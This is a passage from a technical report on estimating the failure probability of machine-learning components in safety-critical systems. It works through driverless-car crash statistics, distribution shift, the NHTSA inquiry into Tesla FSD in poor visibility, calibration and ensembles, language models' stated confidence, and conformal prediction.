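| Sparse data | 0.080 | 0.0083 |
| Main example | 0.018 | 0.0049 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

Dong and colleagues interpret the low estimates as a sign that these classifiers are robust. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is a direct estimate of the failure probability, and in the sparse case it is ten times higher than the method's estimate. The rule for cells without data probably explains part of the gap. If the classifier is consistently wrong throughout such a cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and the method counts its errors as successes. Sparse data leave more cells empty,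 and the gap is largest in the sparse case. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the voting rule is a strong assumption if the classifier has regions where it performs very badly, which are the regions engineers most need to find in a safety assessment.

Images are much harder to handle because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. One of their case studies uses colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, which contain 196,608 values each. Even splitting each value's range in two would produce about 10⁵⁹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Instead, they train a second neural network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test the classifier on small variations of a random sample of the collected images and take a weighted average of the results.

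This makes the calculation feasible but limits it to the neighbourhoods of images already collected, which exclude an image of a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose. The variance reflects only the choice of which images to sample, not errors in the estimated profile or the robustness tests.

The case study with these images concerns a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. Dong and colleagues drew a fault tree for the vehicle coming too close to the equipment, with misclassification as a basic event, and used their model to estimate the classifier's failure probability. The estimate stabilized as they sampled more images, and it fell when they trained the classifier on deliberately altered images (adversarial training). They suggested using the safety record of human divers to set a target for the vehicle, but noted that there may be too little data on divers'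 safety.

A second case study used a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the classifier's average precision, a measure of how accurately it detects signs, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss of this size can make the robot less reliable overall. In both studies, a stable estimate means that sampling more images would not change it much, but more sampling would not remove an error in the operational profile.

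They acknowledge other limits. The method assumes that the collected data follow the operational profile, although developers often balance training data between categories. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, but real variation in lighting may follow a different pattern. A third assumption is that the estimates for different cells are independent, which they say is hard to justify. The model covers only classification, so a full assessment would need separate estimates for whether the system locates objects correctly, detects them in time and tracks them as they move.

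### Evidence from driverless cars

Road testing avoids most of these assumptions by counting crashes of the whole vehicle. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles such a test would take. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study. The test cars would have to cover that distance without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. RAND, where Kalra and Paddock worked, put the injury rate at 77 per 100 million miles, for which the same rule gives only 3.9 million miles.

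Passing the 275-million-mile test would show only that the cars' death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Showing that it is 20% lower takes about 5 billion miles, according to the RAND figure cited in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Human drivers would have about 54 deaths over that distance and the cars about 44. Chance could easily account for the difference in a shorter test.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

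| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These figures come from the company's website, but the methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them, by Kusano and colleagues. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes 55% below. Over 56.7 million miles, the researchers could compare eleven types of crash separately, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that crashes with suspected serious injuries were 85% less frequent over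 the same distance.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than a more demanding benchmark, drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

There are now enough injury and airbag-deployment crashes to compare Waymo with human drivers confidently. The reported reductions imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,024 at the human rate. Serious-injury crashes are rarer, but the evidence is still strong because Waymo had about 3, compared with an expected 58. At 95% confidence, a count of 3 is consistent with a true average of up to 8.8, which would still be an 85% reduction. Waymo leaves out crashes whose severity it could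 not confirm from a police report, but five more serious-injury crashes would still leave an 86% reduction.

There is not yet enough evidence to judge deaths alone. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths would narrowly miss the 95% standard, which requires 275 million miles without a death. With one death on the record, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 21% chance of doing at least as well. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish a separate death rate. The company was recently driving over 4 million miles a week. At 4 million, it would need about 23 more years to reach 5 billion miles. A reduction much larger than 20% could be detected sooner.

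The same limit applies to smaller parts of the record. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and at that rate there is a 15% chance of having none. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

Testing exposes very poor systems much faster. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It crashed about once in 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, so a few thousand miles were enough to reject it.

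The choice of benchmark also affects what the comparison means. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, warns against comparing a fleet driven in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. Its human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing today's average driving, and a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The post adds that an average rate can hide situations where the risk is unusually high.

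An engineer cannot derive the miss probability of a vehicle's camera from the vehicle's low crash rate. Several sensors, the driving software and remote staff all affect that rate, and Waymo's crash counts do not separate their effects.

Waymo also combines the miles driven by successive versions of its software, because each version has too few on its own. If one version stayed in service for three months at 4 million miles a week, it would cover about 52 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 11 serious-injury crashes and fewer than one death, so a large improvement would be detectable for serious injuries but not for deaths.

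## Does a learned component have a stable failure rate?

The camera's miss probability of 0.001 belongs in the fault tree only if engineers have listed the ways the system can fail, the failure rate is stable, and the test obstacles resemble those on the road.

### One camera, several failure rates

The weighted sum that Dong and colleagues calculate over small cells also works for broad conditions, as long as these cover every case without overlap:

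p = Σ P(condition) × P(failure given condition)

The first factor describes the operational profile and the second describes the component. Suppose 1,000 of the test obstacles appeared in fog and the camera missed 60 of them, while it missed 40 of the 99,000 in clear weather. Its miss probability is 0.06 in fog and 0.0004 in clear weather, and the average is still about 0.001.

Now suppose the manufacturer sells the same vehicle, with the same software, in foggier places. The last column below assumes that fog does not affect the radar.

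| Share of obstacles in fog | Camera's miss probability | Relative to the test | Braking system fails once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 7.1 million hours |
| 1% | 0.001 | 1 | 5 million hours |
| 10% | 0.0064 | 6.4 | 1.4 million hours |
| 30% | 0.018 | 18 | 520,000 hours |

Each extra percentage point of fog adds about 0.0006 to the miss probability. The camera's error factor of 1.2 was based on the test counts alone and does not account for this effect of fog. Even with an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile was 0.0038, well below the miss probability at 10% fog.

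The classical method can handle a failure rate that varies with known conditions, because the analyst can treat the share of fog as another uncertain input. If shares of 1% and 10% are equally plausible, the mean share is 5.5% and the mean miss probability is 0.0037. The analyst can calculate this because the test measured the camera both with and without fog.

Fog also comes in spells, so foggy obstacles are not independent trials. If the 1,000 foggy obstacles came from only ten mornings, and some of those fogs were much denser than others, the test resembles a sample of ten more than a sample of 1,000. If the miss rate varies between mornings with a standard deviation equal to its mean, the standard error of the estimated miss rate in fog is about 34% of its value, compared with 13% for independent obstacles.

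Conditions affect pumps as well. A common rule of thumb is that an electric motor's insulation lasts half as long for every 10°C hotter it runs, so the insulation of a pump motor running 20°C hotter lasts about a quarter as long. But the engineer knows that temperature matters, can measure it, and can test a few motors at different temperatures and interpolate between the results.

Interpolation is harder to justify for a learned component. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that safety depends on a similar assumption, that the response to an input between training examples will lie between the responses to those examples, and that some learning methods have difficulty meeting it. Engineers may also not expect the variables that matter. The same report describes a classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.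 An engineer could test a camera at several densities of fog, but would have had no reason to test the bear classifier on different kinds of ground.

### Can engineers list the failures?

The fault tree has one basic event, "the camera misses", which covers every cause of a miss. Engineers can estimate the average probability of a miss without listing the causes. If the test obstacles are a random sample of those encountered in use, rare and strange ones appear in proportion, and the count of misses includes their effect.

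They need the list to predict what happens when conditions change, or to fix the failures. The National Academies report calls many applications of machine learning "open worlds", where a system will encounter new kinds of objects even under the conditions it was designed for. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, gives a related reason why the list stays incomplete. People's intentions for such a system are too varied to specify fully, partly because the environment is unpredictable and partly because the system takes over decisions that a human made with an understanding of the context.

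A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives an idea of how much is missing from the list. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 200 of the camera's 100,000 obstacles were the only ones of their kind, about 0.2% of future obstacles will be of kinds that the test did not contain.

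This affects how much a repair helps. In the extreme case where all 100 misses involved one-off objects, teaching the detector to recognise those objects would barely change its miss rate, because the next 100 misses would involve different ones. For a pump, a few causes such as worn seals usually account for many failures, and a better seal prevents all the failures of that type.

It may not be meaningful to give the camera a probability. The Fraunhofer paper cites a strict condition from Dow (2012) for measuring one. The analyst must know, from logic or from data, the full range of possible outcomes and the structure that produces them. The camera's possible outcomes are known, since it either detects an obstacle or misses it, but the structure may not be, because it includes the mix of obstacles on the road. The paper also separates the integrity of evidence, which a confidence interval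 can express, from its validity, and the camera's error factor of 1.2 concerns only integrity.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in use and those in the training or test data. The National Academies report describes three causes, which affect the formula for p in different ways:

- **A change in the mix.** Training tends to reduce the overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases, so errors increase when those cases become common. This often happens when developers train a medical imaging system at a university hospital and then install it at one with very different patients, such as military veterans. Only P(condition) changes, as in the fog table.
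- **Gaps in the training data.** The system enters conditions that the data covered poorly, so P(failure given condition) is high there and the test may not have measured it.
- **Simulated training data.** Developers often simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to record. The failure rate in simulated fog may then differ from the rate in real fog.

Machine-learning researchers also classify shifts mathematically. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the correct answers change, for example when more of the obstacles are cyclists. In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes, for example if engineers decide that the vehicle should no longer brake for plastic bags.

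Even a small shift in the input data can greatly increase a classifier's error rate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test photographs for ImageNet, a widely used image collection, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing classifiers fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A 12-point drop raises the error rate of a 76% accurate classifier from 24% to 36%. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) made a harder test, *ObjectNet*, by photographing household objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

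Those classifiers are now obsolete, and training on more varied data has helped. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, closed up to three quarters of the gap between ordinary and shifted test sets. The large drops of 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how large the effect is in newer systems.

Deliberate attacks remain difficult to defend against. The RobustBench benchmark measures how often a classifier is still right after an attacker has made small changes to an image. According to the National Academies report, the best classifiers had not scored much above 70% by 2025. Attacks also differ from fog for risk assessment, because an attacker looks for the inputs on which the component fails. The frequency of those inputs therefore depends on the attacker's choices, and past driving provides little information about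 it.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two detectors can have the same test score and behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on degraded images, such as pixelated ones. Copies of a system for detecting eye disease likewise differed on images from a camera type absent from the training data.

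This happens because many settings of a network's parameters fit the data equally well. If every photograph of a bear contains snow and no other photograph does, a classifier that detects snow scores as well as one that detects bears. The data do not determine which one training will produce.

Suppose engineers retrain the braking system's camera detector with different random numbers. The new copy misses 0.0008 of obstacles in clear weather and 0.02 in fog. With 1% fog, it misses about 0.001 of obstacles on average, as the original does. With 30% fog, it would miss 0.0066, just over a third of the original's 0.018.

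Here the engineers can find the difference by scoring foggy images separately, but they cannot do this for a condition that nobody thought to label. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic, and more images of the same kind will not reduce it. It also does not average out over a fleet, because every vehicle has a copy of the same component.

### An investigation into driving in poor visibility

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a learned driving system, performs in fog, glare and dust. FSD steers and brakes the car, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from the system and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras' view was too poor and warn the driver.

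NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage of the inquiry, which began in October 2024. It covered nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla started work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

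These crashes are good evidence that the warning software failed in particular cases, but they do not provide a failure rate. Investigators chose them because visibility was poor, so they cannot show that the system crashes more often in fog than in clear weather without data on the distance driven in each condition. NHTSA also believes the crashes may be undercounted, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently. Each crash also required a second failure, since a human driver was supposed to be watching.

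In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks for much of what an analyst would need to calculate P(failure given condition). It requests the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test data for the warning software contained, and how often that software gave false alarms or missed poor visibility. It asks for less of the data needed for P(condition), because Tesla must state the miles driven each month by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

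The letter also contains questions for Tesla about its public claims, including Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions". A component with no stated limits has to work in all weather, and its test data have to cover that full range.

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* gives a timeline that runs to October 2026 and lists no outcome after the March upgrade. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in the first stage.

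### What retraining does to the evidence

Developers have to keep changing systems that operate in an open world. According to the National Academies report, when a new type of vehicle appears on the road, they have to collect images of it, retrain the detector and possibly change how the car plans its path. Each change makes the earlier evidence less relevant.

Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and said it upgraded every part of the driving network. In October, the company had reported one major collision per 6.0 million miles driven with FSD engaged, over 12 months (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026). Nobody has independently audited that figure, and it describes earlier versions. Tesla also claims that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but has not said how it measured this or what the baseline was. Under the failure-free test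 rule, 18 million miles without a major collision would show with 95% confidence that the new version's collision rate is no higher than the reported one. A large fleet can cover that distance quickly, but not the distance needed to test for rarer events such as fatal crashes in fog.

When engineers fit a better seal to a pump, they know which failures it should affect and can still use most of the records of other failures. Retraining a network can change any of its adjustable numbers, so it may correct the misses in fog and introduce new ones at dusk. Engineers use the word "regression" for a loss of performance caused by an update. The word appears often in Tesla's internal documents on the warning software, and NHTSA has asked the company to define the term and to compare performance across versions.

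Recorded data remain more useful after an update than road experience does. Engineers can run the new camera detector on the same 100,000 images in a few hours, then look at every obstacle that one version detected and the other missed. But if they add the 100 obstacles the old version missed to the training data, the new one will probably recognise them. The old version had already detected the other 99,900, so a nearly perfect score would be weak evidence of the new detector's miss rate on new obstacles. Repeatedly choosing whichever version scores best on the same images also makes the score less informative, though more slowly.

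An analyst can also use the old results as a prior but give them less weight. Suppose the old test, with 100 misses in 100,000 obstacles, is given a tenth of its full weight, so that it counts as 10 misses in 10,000. The new version then misses 20 of 10,000 fresh obstacles. Starting from an almost uninformative prior, the estimated miss rate is 30/20,000, or 0.0015. It would be 120/110,000, or about 0.0011, if the old test had full weight, and 0.002 if the old test were ignored. The counts do not determine the right weight, and the choice matters more here than the statistical uncertainty in the old test.

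### Keeping the component within tested conditions

A manufacturer can limit the conditions in which a system may operate. These conditions are called the system's operational design domain. If the vehicle never drives itself in fog, the camera's miss probability is 0.0004 however foggy the region is. Limiting the conditions also means engineers have fewer of them to test.

The approach can work well for a simple enough function. The Fraunhofer paper cites a safety argument that Burton and colleagues developed in 2021 for a basic learned function. Their argument was convincing because they could establish the relevant properties of the function and its environment with high certainty. Such certainty is much harder to reach for a camera on a public road, because new objects appear even in good weather.

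The vehicle also has to detect when it has left its domain. It can check a map to confirm that it is on a freeway, but it may need a camera to recognise fog. The National Academies report points out that a domain detector with learned components will make errors of its own.

Suppose 10% of obstacles would appear in fog, and the vehicle recognises fog 90% of the time and hands over to the driver whenever it does. About 1.1% of the obstacles the vehicle meets while driving itself are then in fog, and the camera's miss probability is 0.00105, compared with 0.0064 without the limit. An imperfect fog detector therefore brings the rate almost back to the test figure.

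That result holds only if the camera does no worse in the unrecognised fog than in the rest. If both systems struggle most in the same fog, the camera might miss 0.3 of obstacles in the tenth that goes unrecognised, while still averaging 0.06 in fog overall. The miss probability would then be 0.0037. The warning must also come early enough for the driver to act. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, a warning immediately before impact was of no use.

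### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A domain limit covers only conditions that engineers have named. To detect other conditions, they can add a monitor that compares each input with the training data and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The monitor usually compares internal representations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates from an image. Some monitors use the detector's confidence instead, which may be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

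A monitor can detect only differences that the network represents. According to the National Academies report, networks tend to learn only what their training task requires. If every lorry in the training images stood upright, the network may not represent orientation, and a lorry lying on its side might not trigger an alarm. More varied training data make such gaps less likely but cannot guarantee that none remain.

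False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm on 1% of familiar inputs. Then only about one alarm in 106 is genuine. If each alarm made the vehicle brake hard, the monitor could cause more crashes than it prevented, but if engineers raise the alarm threshold to avoid this, the monitor will miss more unfamiliar inputs. NHTSA has asked Tesla what trade-offs it observed when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. A milder response makes false alarms less harmful. The National Academies report suggests that a vehicle that cannot confidently identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down as it approaches, which may let it recognise the object.

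The 95% is itself hard to measure, because testers need a sample of unfamiliar inputs but can collect only the kinds they have thought of. The monitor is therefore another learned component in the fault tree whose failure rate depends on the conditions.

### Reweighting the test data

If the mix of conditions has changed but the component has not, engineers can correct the old test results without driving another mile. They give each test obstacle a weight equal to the share of its condition in use divided by the share in the test. When fog increases from 1% to 10% of obstacles, each foggy obstacle gets a weight of 0.10/0.01, or 10, and each clear-weather obstacle gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The estimate becomes

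(60 × 10 + 40 × 0.91) / 100,000 = 0.0064

This agrees with the fog table. The correction reduces precision only slightly, raising the standard error from 10% of the estimate to about 12%. Dong and colleagues recommend continuing to estimate the key parameters of their reliability model after a system enters service. If those parameters include the mix of inputs, the weights can be kept up to date.

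The method needs enough test cases in every condition that matters. Suppose the test included only ten obstacles in wildfire smoke, but 10% of obstacles are in smoke during a bad summer. Each of the ten then has a weight of 1,000, so a single miss adds 0.01 to the estimate, ten times the original figure. If the test included no obstacles in smoke, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero.

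Reweighting also assumes that the component fails at the same rate in a given condition everywhere. If coastal fog is denser than the fog in the test, the 0.06 is wrong and better weights will not correct it. Engineers could divide fog into several densities and weight each separately, but they would have fewer test obstacles for each density, and the division would help only if density causes the misses.

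## Can a learned component report its own uncertainty?

A learned detector outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, whereas a pump gives no indication of how likely it is to fail on the next demand. If a confidence of 0.99 meant a 1% chance of error, a vehicle could slow down whenever its detector's confidence dropped. Engineers could also average the chances of error over everything a fleet encounters and put the result in the fault tree, without labeling any obstacles by hand.

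This plan has a gap even if the figures are accurate. An object detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, so an obstacle it misses altogether may have no figure. The invented examples below therefore use a simpler detector, which outputs the probability that an image contains an obstacle.

### Calibration

A component is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for perfect calibration as

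P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. No finite test can check this for every value of p, so researchers group the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

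ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the detector gives 1,000 answers.

| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 700 | 665 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.04, or 0.058. The last bin has the smallest gap, but it is the worst for a risk model. At a confidence of 0.99 we would expect 7 errors, but there are 35, five times as many. The first bin has 50 errors instead of 40. A fault tree multiplies failure probabilities, so the ratio between the true and stated error rates matters, but ECE measures the difference.

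Even a very low expected calibration error (ECE) is not enough to show that the braking system's risk estimate is accurate. If the detector's estimated chance of missing an obstacle averages 0.0001 and the true chance is 0.001, the gap is only 0.0009, but the camera's contribution to the risk is ten times the calculated value.

A calibrated confidence can also be uninformative. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a component that outputs the same average probability for every input can be perfectly calibrated. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.999 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same in fog as in clear weather.

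Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards estimates that are calibrated and separate easy inputs from hard ones. But it is no better than ECE at detecting errors in very small probabilities. In the example of 0.0001 and 0.001, the tenfold error adds less than one millionth to the score.

### Softmax and temperature scaling

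A classifier's last layer calculates a score z for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(answer k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

With scores of 4 for "obstacle" and 0 for "clear", the softmax formula gives an obstacle a probability of 0.98. The formula guarantees that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but not that an obstacle is present in 98% of such cases.

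Training penalizes the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Guo and colleagues suggest that this encourages overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can reduce the penalty further only by pushing the probabilities closer to one, even if accuracy on new images does not improve. Most of the networks they tested had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 4% and 10%.

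Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number T before applying the softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the scores of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and the probability of an obstacle falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does not change. For one 110-layer network, which sorted small photographs into 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

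But T is the same for every image. If the detector is overconfident in fog and slightly underconfident in clear weather, a T chosen mostly on clear images can leave its confidence scores in fog as wrong as before.

### Bayesian networks and ensembles

A single network's softmax output doesn't include any doubt about whether training found the right parameters. A Bayesian neural network does include it, by applying Bayes' theorem to the parameters in the way that the beta update applied it to a pump's failure rate. The prediction is then an average over all possible settings θ of the parameters, weighted by their posterior probability:

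p(answer | image, data) = ∫ p(answer | image, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters, so engineers approximate it. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each parameter. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a random selection of units on each pass, and averages the outputs.

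A deep ensemble is a simpler method, in which engineers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their outputs. It makes use of the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found among their 50 copies of one classifier. Three networks might give an obstacle probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 in clear weather but 0.95, 0.40 and 0.15 in fog, where the average of 0.50 correctly indicates doubt. If flaws in the data led all three networks to the same wrong answer, the average would give no sign of the error.

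Ovadia and colleagues compared these methods under distribution shift. They distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths, and calculated the ECE for each combination. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Method | Median ECE | ECE exceeded on the worst quarter of distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 |
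| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Ensembles did best under strong distortion, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. But every method became less reliable as the distortion increased, and good calibration on ordinary test images did not usually carry over to distorted ones.

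### Newer vision models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image classifiers are underconfident on ordinary images, unlike the overconfident networks that Guo and colleagues studied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

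Distribution shift made the newer models look better calibrated. On the new ImageNet photographs that Recht and colleagues collected, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancels the original error in an underconfident model. An engineer can't count on the two errors being the same size. After Hekler and colleagues used temperature scaling to correct the underconfidence of a model called EVA, its ECE under severe distortion was 0.034 higher than without the correction.

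Artificial distortions may differ from the changes that occur in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers and tested them on real changes, such as new hospital scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Ensembles of networks adapted from large pretrained models were the best calibrated. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary data, so an engineer may have to choose which conditions to favour.

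The evidence closest to the braking example comes from *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which tested object detectors on street scenes with and without simulated fog.

| | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | Average precision, clear | Average precision, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.8% | 17.1% | 37.8% | 26.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.8% | 12.1% | 38.8% | 26.4% |

The ensemble's calibration worsened much less in fog, but its ability to detect objects fell just as much. It also took 53 milliseconds per image instead of 11. The ECE covers only objects reported with a confidence above 0.3, so it does not count obstacles that the detectors missed altogether.

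The effect of weather also depends on the type of detector. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the ECE of an older design, Faster R-CNN, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, while YOLO detectors, which are faster, kept a low ECE in all conditions.

An engineer who relies on a detector's confidence therefore needs evidence that this confidence is calibrated in the conditions of use, and then has to judge how good that evidence is. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* borrows the term "uncertainty escalator" for this regress.

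### Confidence stated by language models

Users can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, and the model will give a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) collected such figures from 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The average stated confidence was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right.

The models were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones, which matters more for safety than the average. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age. When the guess had to be within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34% on average, but the true chance was under 10%. If the same pattern holds in other tasks, stated confidence is least reliable on the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

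The best models do considerably better than the average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than random guessing. The score also rewards accuracy, so these differences are not due to calibration alone.

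A model's estimates of its own success can still be very wrong on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. After they removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The probabilities averaged 0.62, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine. Part of the gap may come from the selection, because a list of problems with high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high.

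The probabilities still helped rank the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 that it had rated at 0.75 or more, and 5 of the other 70. A ranking like this can show a supervisor which answers to check first, but a fault tree needs accurate probabilities.

The confidence that small models state may not even rank their answers by how likely they are to be right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A measure calculated from the model's output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated percentage does.

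### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to turn a network's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen average rate, even if those probabilities are incorrect.

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training, and choose an acceptable error rate α.
2. Give each example a calibration score, such as one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A high score means the network did badly.
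3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, calculate the score that each possible answer would have if it were correct, and keep every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 examples and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.07. If the detector gives "clear" 0.95 and "obstacle" 0.05, the set is {clear}. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.10, the set is {clear, obstacle}, and a vehicle programmed to be cautious would brake.

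The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

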